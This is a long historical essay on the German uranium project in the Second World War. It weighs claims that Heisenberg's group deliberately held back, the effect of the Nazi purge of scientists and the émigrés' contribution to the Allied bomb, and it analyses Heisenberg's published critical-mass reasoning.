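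The scientists also had reasons both to claim and to deny that they had held back. Holding back made them look better to foreigners than failing did, but it could look like treason to Germans, and Gerlach feared that Germans would regard them as "the ones who have sabotaged everything". Popp and de Klerk think this fear may explain why none of them boasted after the war of having denied Hitler a bomb. It may well have kept some of them quiet, but von Weizsäcker's later statements make it harder to believe that they held back for moral reasons. Landsman reports that von Weizsäcker told a biographer of his family that he had once hoped the bomb would give him enough political influence to make Hitler see reason and end the war. By this account, he gave up that hope because he saw in 1941 that Germany could not build a bomb.

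### What did Heisenberg tell Bohr?

Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in September 1941 might have settled the question, because it came before the army's decision and because Bohr, who had been something like a father to him, was an outsider. Heisenberg was in occupied Copenhagen on one of a series of trips to lecture at German cultural institutes. The two men talked in private, and the conversation damaged their friendship.

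Heisenberg wrote in his memoirs that he had wanted to discuss with Bohr the morality of working on nuclear energy in wartime. Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, thinks he wanted Bohr's opinion on what the world's nuclear physicists could do or prevent now that weapons were possible in the long run, and that Bohr misunderstood his cautious approach. Elisabeth Heisenberg goes furthest, saying that her husband was trying to signal that Germany would not and could not build a bomb.

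Bohr drafted letters to Heisenberg about the meeting but did not send them. The Niels Bohr Archive released them in February 2002, ten years earlier than planned. In one from 1957, the year after Jungk's book appeared, Bohr wrote that he clearly remembered the conversation. He recalled that Heisenberg was confident Germany would win. According to Bohr, Heisenberg also gave him to understand that he was leading a German programme to develop atomic weapons and was completely familiar with the details.

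Von Weizsäcker, who was 89, replied the next day that Bohr's memory was deeply mistaken. He said the German scientists had already stopped working on a bomb by September 1941, and that Heisenberg had tried to persuade Bohr that Britain and America should not build one either. Landsman thinks the letters destroyed what credibility the accounts by Jungk and Powers still had.

Bohr was recalling his conversation with Heisenberg 16 years later, and if he understood that Germany had a real bomb programme, he was wrong on that point. Von Weizsäcker was recalling the same period after 60 years, and his version fits the documents less well, as his own 1941 patent application shows. If Heisenberg proposed that both sides hold back, he must have thought the Allies could build a bomb, yet at Farm Hall he was one of the last to believe they had. Whatever Heisenberg intended, Bohr did not leave the meeting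 thinking the Germans were holding back.

Even the technical content of the conversation is uncertain. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Hans Bethe's recollection that Bohr came to Los Alamos at the end of 1943, told Oppenheimer that Heisenberg had talked about an atomic bomb, and drew from memory a sketch that Heisenberg had shown him. Peierls calls the sketch a crude drawing of a reactor. But in the released papers, Bohr seems to agree with Heisenberg that they had no technical discussion.

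### Harteck's dry ice

The best case for deliberate obstruction concerns an experiment in Hamburg in the spring of 1940. Harteck wanted to build a pile with dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) as the moderator. Very cold carbon slows neutrons further than carbon at room temperature, and slower neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so a cold pile needs less material. The ice would have been useless in a reactor meant to produce heat, but Harteck only wanted to show that a chain reaction was possible. He borrowed 15 tonnes of ice through his contacts in the chemical industry, so the experiment cost almost nothing.

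He then asked Diebner and Heisenberg to lend him all the uranium they had. They sent him 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. According to a recent calculation that Popp and de Klerk cite, a self-sustaining reaction would have needed at least 12 and perhaps as much as 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, depending on the arrangement, so he received about 1 to 1.5 per cent of the necessary amount.

Wirtz, who worked in the Berlin group, wrote long afterwards that he found this hard to understand. He thought Harteck would most probably have shown that neutrons multiplied in his pile, and that this would have changed the course of the whole project. He attributed the decision to rivalry, suggesting that Diebner may have wanted to keep such experiments for himself. Landsman writes that Heisenberg was also competitive, which led him to take much of the uranium for his own experiments and sometimes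 deny Harteck and Diebner a fair share.

Popp and de Klerk think the scientists held back on purpose. In a postwar interview, Heisenberg admitted that he had opposed Harteck's "big experiment" with "twenty tons of dirty uranium oxide", because Harteck wanted to "do the whole project at once". They infer that Heisenberg knew what Harteck needed and feared that success would provoke a much larger programme. They add that Diebner, a junior official in a strict hierarchy, would have risked dismissal if he had blocked a breakthrough out of selfishness.

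The argument about Diebner is hard to reconcile with the paper's own evidence that his superiors took little interest in the project. His chief talked of "atomic nonsense", so Diebner probably had a good deal of freedom. Heisenberg's admission is also ambiguous. He may have objected to someone else doing "the whole project at once" simply because he wanted to do it himself, and he may have learned the figure of 20 tonnes later.

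It is also unclear whether anybody could have given Harteck 12 tonnes that spring. Mines in the Czech lands were yielding only about ten tonnes of uranium a year, and Germany did not capture the large Belgian stocks until May. But the shortage doesn't explain why he received so little. By the end of 1940, Wirtz's piles in Berlin contained about 6.8 tonnes of oxide. Half of that might have been enough to give Harteck a useful measurement, even if his pile could not sustain a chain reaction. After May there was enough Belgian uranium for a proper attempt, but nobody tried again. Harteck did not believe the later verdict that carbon was unsuitable, but Diebner persuaded him to work instead on uranium enrichment, a possible route to a bomb. That would have been an odd choice if the aim was to avoid building one.

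The evidence therefore supports rivalry at least as well as restraint. With either motive, Heisenberg and Diebner would have kept the uranium in Berlin.

### A strategy of avoidance?

Harteck's experiment is one of a dozen "peculiarities" that Popp and de Klerk used in 2023 to build the most ambitious recent version of the restraint theory. Others include the lack of cyclotrons, the lack of work on plutonium, the division of the heavy water, and the failure to go beyond experiments with piles too small to sustain a chain reaction. Each slowed the project. Popp and de Klerk conclude that this "cannot be a coincidence" and that there must have been a strategy.

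Popp and de Klerk think the scientists held back without conspiring, since the groups hardly met and did not trust one another. In their account, Heisenberg set the direction, the others deferred to him, and Army Ordnance went along for its own reasons. Its head, Leeb, feared that Nazi politicians would force a hopeless project on him at the expense of better weapons. Laymen would have seen a chain reaction as proof that a bomb was possible, so it suited both Heisenberg and the army to announce a chain reaction as the goal and never reach it. Popp and de Klerk consider these motives mainly practical but do not rule out ethical ones.

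Heisenberg's statements are the best evidence for the claim that the German scientists held back on purpose. He said after the war that his group had to "avoid being committed to making a big effort towards an atomic bomb" because they were afraid that somebody would otherwise say, "Now let's go for the atomic bomb". In 1968 he added, "I wouldn't like to idealize this; we did it also for our personal safety." This admission of self-interest makes his account more credible than von Weizsäcker's talk of principle. His account also agrees with what he did in 1942, when he described the bomb to officials but did not ask for the means to build one.

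There is also one reasonably clear case of obstruction. After the German army occupied Paris, it sent the physicist Wolfgang Gentner to finish the cyclotron in Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory. Gentner agreed with Joliot-Curie that it would not be used for military purposes, and a technician made sure it was out of order whenever a member of the Uranium Club wanted to use it. The authorities recalled Gentner after somebody denounced him for being too friendly to the French, but his successor carried on in the same way. Heisenberg prevented the removal of Bohr's cyclotron from Copenhagen to Berlin. That slowed research on plutonium, but he also had a personal motive, which was to protect Bohr's institute.

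The general argument is weaker than these cases. A project with little money and low priority would also have been slow in every respect, so slowness throughout is not evidence of a strategy. Some of the peculiarities have simpler explanations. Popp and de Klerk infer from the piles' lack of control rods that the designers never meant them to sustain a reaction. But they also report that Heisenberg wrongly believed a pile would settle at a steady temperature by itself. Somebody who believed that would not have thought control rods essential.

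They have since withdrawn one of the twelve. In 2023 they called the choice of heavy water over carbon unjustified and its official explanation implausible. In 2026 Popp and colleagues, now with Reed, wrote that the choice was correct, because German graphite was less pure than American graphite. The 2026 paper doesn't mention a strategy. They write only "We will never know" about whether the physicists were deliberately keeping their distance from the regime.

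The behaviour of the scientists also suggests that they wanted a working pile. Gerlach told his colleagues that since Hahn had discovered fission, the Germans should at least be the first to use it. At Farm Hall, Wirtz was still angry that Gerlach and Diebner had tried to take the pile from his group, which suggests that he was not trying to delay it. Landsman describes Heisenberg's effort to finish a pile at the end of the war as almost irrational, and thinks Heisenberg wanted to impress the Allies with it.

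### Walker, Rose and Landsman on restraint

Walker, Rose and Landsman made their main objections before 2023, in response to Heisenberg, Jungk or Powers, but much of what they say also applies to Popp and de Klerk's newer theory. Walker asked in 1990 why the scientists would obstruct a bomb that they already thought impossible in wartime. Popp and de Klerk have a fair answer: Hitler was capable of ordering a bomb whether or not it was feasible, and the scientists would have been blamed for the failure. Walker's other objection, that the documents do not show any deliberate hindrance, is harder to answer. Popp and de Klerk admit that their interpretation "cannot be proven", because no internal papers of Army Ordnance survive.

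Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), argued that Heisenberg did not hold back on purpose. In his view, Heisenberg did not recommend a serious attempt because he mistakenly believed that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and the talk of restraint was a cover for this mistake. Rose thought that Heisenberg would have built the bomb if he had been able to. Landsman accepts that Heisenberg did not understand the bomb, but thinks that Rose greatly exaggerates the importance of the mistake and never gives Heisenberg the benefit of the doubt.

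Landsman's own objection is that people with only a tentative grasp of nuclear weapons could not credibly claim to have refrained from building them for moral reasons. This is decisive against Jungk's and Powers's accounts, which both require the Germans to have understood the weapons. It is less decisive against Popp and de Klerk, who say the Germans avoided finding out. They quote Frayn's line that if Heisenberg withheld the fatal knowledge, "it was from himself".

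### Restraint and indifference look alike

A physicist who deliberately avoids working out the size of a bomb leaves the same gap in the records as one who lacks the interest to do it. Either one asks for little money, accepts delays, and spends his evenings studying cosmic rays. In a police state, a physicist who is holding back on purpose has every reason not to write that down, so even a careful search of the files will not distinguish the two.

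Concealment is easier to test for, because a person must know an answer to hide it. By the evening of 6 August 1945 the Americans had used the bomb, so Heisenberg had nothing left to protect, yet he gave Hahn a muddled account of how much uranium-235 it needed. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he understood the matter better and was still hiding it. He also reported good news about the pile during the war. When his Leipzig experiment first showed neutrons multiplying in 1942, he and Döpel wrote that simply enlarging the arrangement would give a working reactor. He would have been unlikely to write that if he had been trying to avoid any visible success.

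Heisenberg seems to have avoided asking for a bomb programme and to have been glad that nobody ordered one. Gottstein says Heisenberg was relieved to escape the choice between building a bomb for Hitler and risking his life by refusing. His relief is plausible, but it came after he had decided that a bomb was impractical, so it cannot explain that decision or show what he would have done if he had thought a bomb was within reach. Peierls, who had known him since the 1920s, said that what he would have done was anybody's guess.

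## How much scientific talent had Germany lost?

The ten men at Farm Hall came from a scientific community that the Nazi government had purged 12 years earlier. On 7 April 1933 the government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which forced officials who were "not of Aryan descent" into retirement and allowed the dismissal of anyone considered politically unreliable. Most German professors were civil servants, and further decrees extended the law to other university staff. One Jewish grandparent was enough to make a person "non-Aryan", so Christians with Jewish ancestry lost their posts too. The law exempted people who had been in office since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Some exempt scientists left anyway, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber, and the government abolished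 the exemption in 1935.

### Counting the loss

The Nuclear Museum says that a quarter of German physicists lost their jobs, and Popp and de Klerk say the same of physics professors. More detailed counts are lower. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used university calendars to list everyone licensed to teach physics at the 33 German universities at the beginning of 1933. The government dismissed 39 of these 287 people (13.6 per cent) by the end of 1934 and nine more by 1940. This count omits younger researchers without a licence to teach, which is presumably why *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany*, in Physics Today, traced more people, 129 physicists, from a list that a relief organisation drew up in 1936.

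The 39 were much better physicists than average, at least by the standards of academic publishing. Between 1925 and 1932 they had written about a fifth of the whole group's articles in leading journals. Their share rose to 39 per cent when Waldinger weighted the articles by how often other scientists cited them over the next 50 years. They included six of the group's 15 past or future Nobel Prize winners, and they were on average five years younger than those who stayed.

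Losses varied widely between universities. Göttingen lost nine of its 21 physicists and the two Berlin universities lost 14 of their 59, while 17 of the 33 universities lost none. Göttingen lost an even larger share of its mathematicians, ten of 17. The Nuclear Museum repeats a story that Rust, the education minister, asked the mathematician David Hilbert at a banquet whether his institute had really suffered from the departure of the Jews. Hilbert answered that it hadn't suffered: "It just doesn't exist anymore!"

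Losses also varied between fields. Fischer (1988), in *Der quantitative Beitrag der nach 1933 emigrierten Naturwissenschaftler zur deutschsprachigen physikalischen Forschung*, estimated that scientists who later emigrated had written about 11 per cent of German physics papers between 1925 and 1933, far below the 30 per cent that scholars had assumed. Their share was less than 4 per cent in acoustics but more than 25 per cent in quantum theory. Nuclear theory depends on quantum theory, so Germany's losses were heaviest in the kind of physics that a bomb required.

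Still, citations are an imperfect guide to who could have built a pile or a bomb. Albert Einstein, one of the émigrés, wrote famous papers but would have been of little use in designing either. Germany also had a large pool of talent to begin with. Scientists at German universities won 27 per cent of the physics Nobel Prizes between 1910 and 1940, more than those of any other country, and nine of Waldinger's 15 laureates stayed.

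### Did the dismissals make the remaining scientists worse?

Losing good colleagues might also have harmed the scientists who stayed. Waldinger tested this by following physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938 and comparing departments that lost people with those that did not. The dismissals make a good natural experiment because the government chose its victims for their ancestry or politics, not because their departments were declining.

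Waldinger found no sign that scientists published less, or less influential, work after losing colleagues in their own department. The estimates for physics are precise enough to rule out all but a tiny effect, even from the loss of a Nobel laureate. However, losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average physicist's output by about 13 per cent, though only if they had worked together recently.

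The effect on students was larger. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) covers everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. When the quality of a department's professors, measured by citations, was one standard deviation higher, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. The study did not cover physicists, but if the result carries over to them, the purge would have harmed the generation that was starting work when the war began.

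A third study, Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), compared the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. It found that losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists weighted by quality, reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction lasted. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital to wartime bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

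These results describe the average output of published papers, so they cannot show whether a secret project employing fewer than 100 people would have gone better with the exiles. In a group that small, one person with the right idea might have changed the outcome. The results do count against the view that the physicists who stayed became less capable because their colleagues had left. Waldinger suggests that losing local colleagues did little harm because German scientists travelled, met and wrote to one another so much. However, Army Ordnance's secrecy order cut off much of that contact, so a physicist who had lost a good critic in his own department could no longer easily find another elsewhere.

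### What the émigrés did for the Allies

The strongest case for a decisive loss rests on what the exiles did next. Everyone in this table had studied or worked in Germany before 1933.

| Scientist | Before exile | Work for the Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Frisch | Austrian physicist in Hamburg, dismissed in 1933 | Wrote the 1940 memorandum with Peierls, then ran experiments with near-critical amounts of uranium-235 at Los Alamos |
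| Rudolf Peierls | Born in Berlin, abroad on a fellowship in 1933 | Worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion and led a group studying implosion at Los Alamos |
| Hans Bethe | Tübingen, dismissed in 1933 | Headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos |
| Eugene Wigner | Hungarian, at the Technical University of Berlin | Led the Chicago group that worked out the design of the Hanford piles |
| Leo Szilard | Hungarian, at the University of Berlin | Thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, worked with Fermi on the pile and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite |
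| Franz Simon | Breslau, left in 1933 | Showed the MAUD committee how a gaseous diffusion plant could work |
| John von Neumann | Hungarian mathematician, in Berlin and Princeton | Helped to design the explosive charges that crushed the plutonium |
| Klaus Fuchs | Communist student who fled in 1933 | Did calculations on gaseous diffusion and implosion, and passed secrets to the Soviet Union |

These people worked on almost every part of the bomb, and the British project of 1940 is hard to imagine without Frisch, Peierls and Simon. But the table leaves out émigrés who were not a loss to Germany. Enrico Fermi, who built the first working pile, left Italy. So did Emilio Segrè, who discovered in 1944 that plutonium made in a pile spontaneously emits too many neutrons for the simplest kind of bomb. Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark. Many other leading figures were American or British by birth, including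 Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Chadwick and Glenn Seaborg, whose team at Berkeley first made plutonium.

A more telling loss for Germany may have been Lise Meitner, who founded the physics department of Hahn's institute in 1917. Jewish Review of Books' *The Nuclear Option* calls her one of the world's leading experts on radioactivity. She took no part in the bomb project, so the Allies gained little from her beyond her share in explaining fission, but Germany lost a critic of its uranium research. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a theorist at the institute, published an influential article warning that a chain reaction in uranium might explode like a volcano. Popp and de Klerk point out that he was writing about natural uranium, which cannot explode, and that only Meitner, by then in Sweden, noticed how flawed the article was. The head of Army Ordnance discussed the article with his scientific advisers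 that summer.

### Who stayed

Heisenberg had won a Nobel Prize for his part in creating quantum mechanics, and Valiunas's *The Most Dangerous Possible German* calls his mind the most formidable and most feared on the German project. His talent was for bold theoretical guesses. At 20 he had used half-integer quantum numbers, which the accepted theory did not allow, to explain a puzzle about the light that atoms emit. But the uranium work required patient calculation with uncertain measurements, and he soon left most of that to others.

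Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was probably the group's best nuclear theorist. In 1935 he published a formula for the binding energy of nuclei that physicists still use. In 1940 he proposed element 93 as a new explosive, but corrected this to element 94 when an American paper showed that element 93 soon decays into it.

The experimentalists and chemists were also strong. Hahn was among the best radiochemists in the world. Walther Bothe of Heidelberg was a leading experimental physicist who would share the 1954 Nobel Prize for work he had done before the war. Klaus Clusius had co-invented the separation tube that Frisch and Peierls wanted to use. Walther Gerlach became known in the 1920s for an experiment on the magnetism of atoms, but he was not a nuclear physicist. His partner in that experiment, Otto Stern, had left Hamburg in 1933.

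Paul Harteck, who took over Stern's post, may have been the most useful of them. He improved the Norwegian heavy water process, whose output eventually rose from 10 to 180 kilograms a month. When Clusius's tubes worked badly with the only practical uranium gas, he and a colleague switched in the autumn of 1941 to a centrifuge designed by an American physicist, Jesse Beams. After the war Beams examined their work, which Popp and colleagues describe, and concluded that they had seen the method's promise but finished the war "far behind" where the Americans had been at the end of 1943. The Americans had stopped supporting their own centrifuge work at that point, without having produced a usable machine.

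Good physicists also worked outside the centre of the project. Fritz Houtermans, who worked in a private laboratory, outlined a plutonium-producing reactor in August 1941. Hans Jensen, who helped with the centrifuge, shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work on the structure of the nucleus. Germany had enough people to work out the theory of a bomb, but it did not have a large number of them working on it full-time in one place, as Los Alamos did.

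### Politics and conscription

The government also damaged physics in ways other than expelling scientists. A small group of physicists led by two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, campaigned for a "German Physics" free of relativity and much of quantum theory, which they considered Jewish. Their hostility predated the regime. Einstein had clashed with antisemites and conservative physicists before 1933, according to *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (Hoffmann and Walker, 2004).

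In 1937 an SS newspaper attacked Heisenberg as a "white Jew", a term for non-Jews who supposedly thought like Jews. He wanted to succeed his old teacher Arnold Sommerfeld in Munich, but in 1939 the chair went to an opponent of modern physics who did not specialize in quantum theory. After the attack, the SS investigated Heisenberg and interrogated him several times at its Berlin headquarters. Himmler eventually cleared him, but Popp and de Klerk think the experience left him anxious not to raise doubts about his loyalty again.

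Waldinger reports that historians agree the campaign for German Physics never had much influence on physicists as a whole. It probably harmed recruitment and morale more than anyone's understanding of physics, since the members of the Uranium Club used quantum theory throughout the war. Conscription did more direct damage because it took ten young staff the project already had from the Berlin institute in 1941, though this would have hurt a project with any amount of talent.

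### Why had Germany no cyclotron?

A cyclotron uses a magnet to drive charged particles round in a widening spiral until they are fast enough to break up nuclei or produce strong beams of neutrons. In 1939 there were 14 in operation worldwide: nine in the United States, two each in England and Japan, and one in Denmark. Another 27 were under construction. Germany had none, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn.

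The lack of a cyclotron mattered most for plutonium. Seaborg's group at Berkeley used one to make 0.3 micrograms of plutonium-239 by late March 1941, and by late May had shown that slow neutrons split it more readily than uranium-235. The Americans therefore knew that plutonium would work before they had a reactor to make it in. Hahn could not make plutonium or test how readily it split without a cyclotron. The Vienna group also needed one, because its natural sources gave neutrons of the wrong energies.

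Bothe's cyclotron in Heidelberg took six years to build and began running only in the autumn of 1944. Plans for another at Leipzig, Heisenberg's university, filled a thick file between April 1937 and June 1944, but nobody built it. The research laboratory of the German post office began building one but did not finish it before the war ended.

Germany was already behind in cyclotrons in 1937, more than a year before Hahn discovered fission, so the shortage cannot have begun with scientists avoiding them so as not to learn anything that might lead to a bomb, as Popp and de Klerk suspect they did. Lack of money is a more likely cause, because German physics had been poor since the First World War and cyclotrons were expensive. Gentner had got the Paris cyclotron running the winter before Heisenberg turned down Speer's offer, so the problem was not a lack of experience, as Heisenberg claimed.

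Speer made his offer in June 1942, too late for a new machine to help much, given how long the one in Heidelberg took to build. A machine ordered in 1940 could have helped more, although Popp and colleagues think even that would probably have come too late for a plutonium bomb.

### A theorist's project?

The physicist and historian Holton (1981) thought that historians had overlooked a difference in scientific style. Heisenberg, who had top responsibility in Germany and supplied many of the essential ideas, was a theorist who had been able to avoid serious training in experimental physics. His pile design was impractical. Holton also thought that at least one crucial early measurement had gone wrong, and that younger people in the laboratory found it hard to correct a professor who had made up his mind. Oppenheimer was also a theorist, but he agreed to lead Los Alamos only if he had an experimental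 physicist, John Manley, as his assistant, and he talked easily with experimenters of any age.

Popp and de Klerk offer some support for this when they explain why Heisenberg kept using flat plates of uranium long after Diebner's cubes had done better. They think he kept the plates because they made the calculations easier and because experiments interested him only as tests of theory, not because he was stubborn. Nobody in the project noticed the mistakes in his 1939 reactor report before the war ended, and Popp and de Klerk think his reputation discouraged people from looking.

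Other parts of Holton's argument have held up less well. He was referring to Bothe's measurement of graphite, which Popp and colleagues, citing recent research, say was correct for the graphite Bothe had. The German project also had plenty of experimenters, including Bothe, Harteck, Döpel and Diebner, and Diebner went ahead with his cubes despite Heisenberg. Höcker, one of Heisenberg's colleagues, even worked out a method for calculating them.

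Comparing theorists with experimenters also leaves out the engineers. American physicists had to work with Groves and DuPont, whose engineers cared about whether a plant would run. The Uranium Club had no graduate engineers because nobody had decided to build anything large. German engineers were building rockets for the same army, whose weapons office ran well-organised research on explosives and ballistics. A more ambitious uranium project would have brought such engineers in, so the academic style of the German work was partly a result of its small size.

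Hierarchy is harder to explain in this way. It came from the universities, as Holton says, and the émigrés had been trained in the same system. Peierls and Teller had both been Heisenberg's students. Abroad, they worked with people who did not owe him their careers and had no reason to defer to him. The expulsions may therefore have helped the Allies more by moving these physicists than by depriving Germany of their skill.

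### The émigrés' opinion of those who stayed

The former colleagues of the physicists who remained in Germany were best placed to judge them, and most thought a German bomb was entirely possible. Popp and de Klerk use this as evidence against the talent explanation. Wigner went furthest, warning that the Germans might build a 100-megawatt reactor and finish six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942.

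Wigner's warning is a poor measure of German ability, because no country could have met that timetable. Fermi's pile, which produced almost no power, did not run until December of that year. The émigrés were also imagining the worst, as war planners should, and most of them had no recent knowledge of German research. When Peierls and Fuchs looked at it, they were less worried. In a report that probably dates from late 1941, Fuchs examined a paper by Houtermans on the energy needed to separate isotopes. He judged the paper to be of little practical value, though he warned that it could be a "blind". In August 1942 they surveyed about six months of German publications and found mostly matters of minor importance. These reports are better evidence of how little work the Germans seemed to be doing than of how well they could have done it.

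Popp and de Klerk also argue that the German project required nothing beyond the abilities of the scientists who remained. This is true of the small research project Germany had, and probably also of a first theory of the bomb, for which Frisch and Peierls used methods that any good nuclear theorist knew.

Los Alamos employed about 2,500 physicists, chemists, engineers and other specialists at its peak, and needed many of the best to make the plutonium bomb work. To build a bomb, Germany would have had to find such people among those it had not expelled or sent to the front. It never got far enough to find out whether it could.

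## What did the German scientists get wrong, and was it for want of ability or of effort?

The Germans did enough physics for their mistakes to be evidence about their ability and motivation. A mistake suggests a lack of ability if it survived years of hard work, or a lack of interest if nobody looked for it. For each well-known mistake, it helps to ask whether a capable physicist who badly wanted the answer would have caught it, and whether anybody in Germany did.

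### Eighty collisions

On 6 August 1945, Heisenberg and Hahn twice discussed how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. At dinner, before the official announcement, Heisenberg could not believe that the Americans had ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked whether 30 kilograms would do. Heisenberg thought that amount would not explode, because the mean free path was too big. Hahn then asked why Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms and now said two tons. (One of the two figures in tons is probably a mishearing.) Heisenberg would not commit himself, saying that it might take 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms and that "we don't know the order of magnitude".

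Later that evening he gave Hahn an argument, which Bernstein and Cassidy print with a commentary:

1. In pure uranium-235 every neutron produces two more, so the number of neutrons doubles at each step.
2. Making 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram, takes about 80 doublings, and so 80 collisions one after another.
3. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and then sets off in a new direction. Something that takes 80 random steps typically ends up √80, or about nine, steps from where it started.
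4. The lump must therefore have a radius of about 54 centimetres, "and that would be about a ton".

The last step contains an arithmetic error. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry.

Heisenberg's reasoning is also wrong, because he assumed that the whole chain of 80 neutrons had to stay inside the metal. A chain reaction can continue even when some neutrons escape. If each fission releases two neutrons and fewer than half of them escape or are absorbed without causing fission, the number still grows. The critical mass depends only on this balance between production and escape. The count of 80 instead affects how much of the metal splits before the bomb blows itself apart.

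Bernstein and Cassidy say that the critical radius is very roughly one mean free path. Heisenberg's figure of 6 centimetres for the mean free path would then have given a critical mass of about 17 kilograms, though they print 1 kilogram, apparently by mistake. The modern value for the mean free path between fissions is nearer 17 centimetres, and the critical radius of a bare sphere is about half that, which gives a mass of 46 kilograms.

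### The lecture of 14 August

Eight days later Heisenberg lectured to the other prisoners on how the bomb worked, and this time he started from the balance between neutrons produced inside the sphere and neutrons escaping through its surface. He described the neutrons with a diffusion equation, the kind of equation that also describes how heat spreads through a solid. In Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, the critical radius that follows for a sphere inside a thick reflector is

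R = (π/2) × √( s × f / 3(ν − 1) )

where s is the average distance a neutron travels between scatterings, f is the average distance between fissions, and ν is the number of neutrons that each fission releases. The number 80 does not appear.

Heisenberg had most of the numbers he needed. He worked out from the Berlin pile experiments that a fission releases between 2 and 2.5 neutrons, and he knew that all heavy elements scatter fast neutrons about equally well. But he did not know how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, because the Germans had never had any to test. He therefore tried fission cross-sections from 0.5 to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and got a critical radius between 13.7 and 6.2 centimetres. By Meyer and Schwarz's arithmetic, this is a mass between 205 and 19 kilograms. (Heisenberg's own lower figure was 16.)

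With the modern cross-section, about 1.2 on the same scale, his formula gives roughly 55 kilograms. This is the right order of magnitude but somewhat too high, because a reflector should bring the mass below that of a bare sphere. Meyer and Schwarz trace part of the excess to a constant that he did not explain and his own data do not support.

| Estimate | Uranium-235 needed |
|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 kg |
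| American panel, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg |
| Army Ordnance, February 1942 | 10 to 100 kg (uranium-235 or plutonium) |
| Heisenberg to Hahn, 6 August 1945 | "about a ton", properly 13 tons |
| Heisenberg's lecture, 14 August 1945 | 19 to 205 kg, with a reflector |
| Modern value | 46 kg for a bare sphere |

### Could he have done it in 1939?

Heisenberg had derived nearly the same formula in his December 1939 report. He imagined a uranium sphere with a neutron source at its centre, and compared the number of neutrons leaving the sphere with the number the source supplied. In a thick reflector, the ratio is 1/cos(R/l), where R is the sphere's radius and l is a length that depends on the material. The ratio becomes infinite when R reaches (π/2) × l, and the sphere then no longer needs a source. This is the critical radius, although Heisenberg was thinking of a reactor.

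To apply his reactor theory to a bomb, Heisenberg only had to put in numbers for fast neutrons and pure uranium-235. Meyer and Schwarz do this with data from the report itself, assume like Frisch and Peierls that every collision causes a fission, and get a radius of 3.1 centimetres and a mass of 2.3 kilograms. That mass is far too low, but the army would have learned from it that a bomb might be feasible. Bernstein, in *Heisenberg and the critical mass* (2002), found it remarkable that Heisenberg did not take this step. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, thinks the people arguing about Heisenberg have not understood the 1939 paper well enough.

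Heisenberg could also have learned the method from Peierls. According to APS's *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, Peierls's treatment of critical size was in the open literature when war broke out, which makes Heisenberg's misunderstanding "all the more remarkable". Peierls himself, however, had not thought of a bomb made of pure uranium-235 until Frisch asked him about it. The mathematics was easy for both men, but Heisenberg had not considered that question.

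### Where did the army's figure come from?

Somebody in Germany seems to have found roughly the right critical mass by February 1942, when Army Ordnance estimated 10 to 100 kilograms. Meyer and Schwarz agree with Walker that Heisenberg must have been responsible for that figure, whoever wrote it down. Hahn remembered hearing 50 kilograms from him. Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, recalled that Hahn and Heisenberg had both told him a few kilograms. Field Marshal Milch remembered asking in June 1942 how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, and Heisenberg answering that it would be about the size of a pineapple. Von Ardenne and Milch told these stories after the war, but Hahn made his remark spontaneously and in private.

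Hahn's recollection is evidence against Rose's view that Heisenberg believed throughout the war that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. Rose based this view on Heisenberg's having used the 80-collision argument since 1940. Meyer and Schwarz also find that Rose misread the 1939 report, mistaking neutrons from the source for neutrons from fission.

Their own explanation of 6 August is less convincing. They think that Heisenberg knew the right order of magnitude and hid it, because he suspected microphones and hoped to bargain with German knowledge. On this view, the 80 collisions were just a simple picture for Hahn, who was a chemist. But when Diebner asked in July whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed at the idea. A correct picture, in which a sphere must be big enough to keep about half its neutrons, would also have been simpler than a random walk. Powers defended the random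 walk as a kind of shorthand, but a correspondent in The New York Review of Books replied that this was "totally wrong".

Bernstein told Meyer and Schwarz that he had long been puzzled why Heisenberg, if he had once done the calculation correctly, did it wrongly for Hahn. One answer is that he had never done it carefully. He could have taken a rough figure from a colleague or a quick guess, and then been unable to justify it when he had to. A version of his Farm Hall calculation with the constant corrected gives 9 to 97 kilograms, almost exactly the army's range. This is weak evidence that the army's range came from such a calculation, because the American panel's range was also similar, and anybody who tried a few plausible cross-sections would have got a similar range. No German calculation from before 1945 has turned up.

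A capable physicist who cared would have caught this mistake. Heisenberg's admission that he had never worked out the figure fits his 1939 report.

### Did the Germans think a bomb was a runaway reactor?

In *Alsos*, Goudsmit printed drawings of the spherical German piles and labelled them "Germany's atom bomb". Walker says the Germans "never made" the error of confusing a reactor with a bomb. Rose argued that they did. In his account, they thought a bomb of pure uranium-235 would need tons of the isotope, and saw an unstable reactor, with highly enriched uranium and a moderator, as a way around this. Popp and colleagues list several physicists who have also disputed Walker's interpretation of the project, including Hans Bethe, J. M. Logan and Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures on the bomb at Los Alamos.

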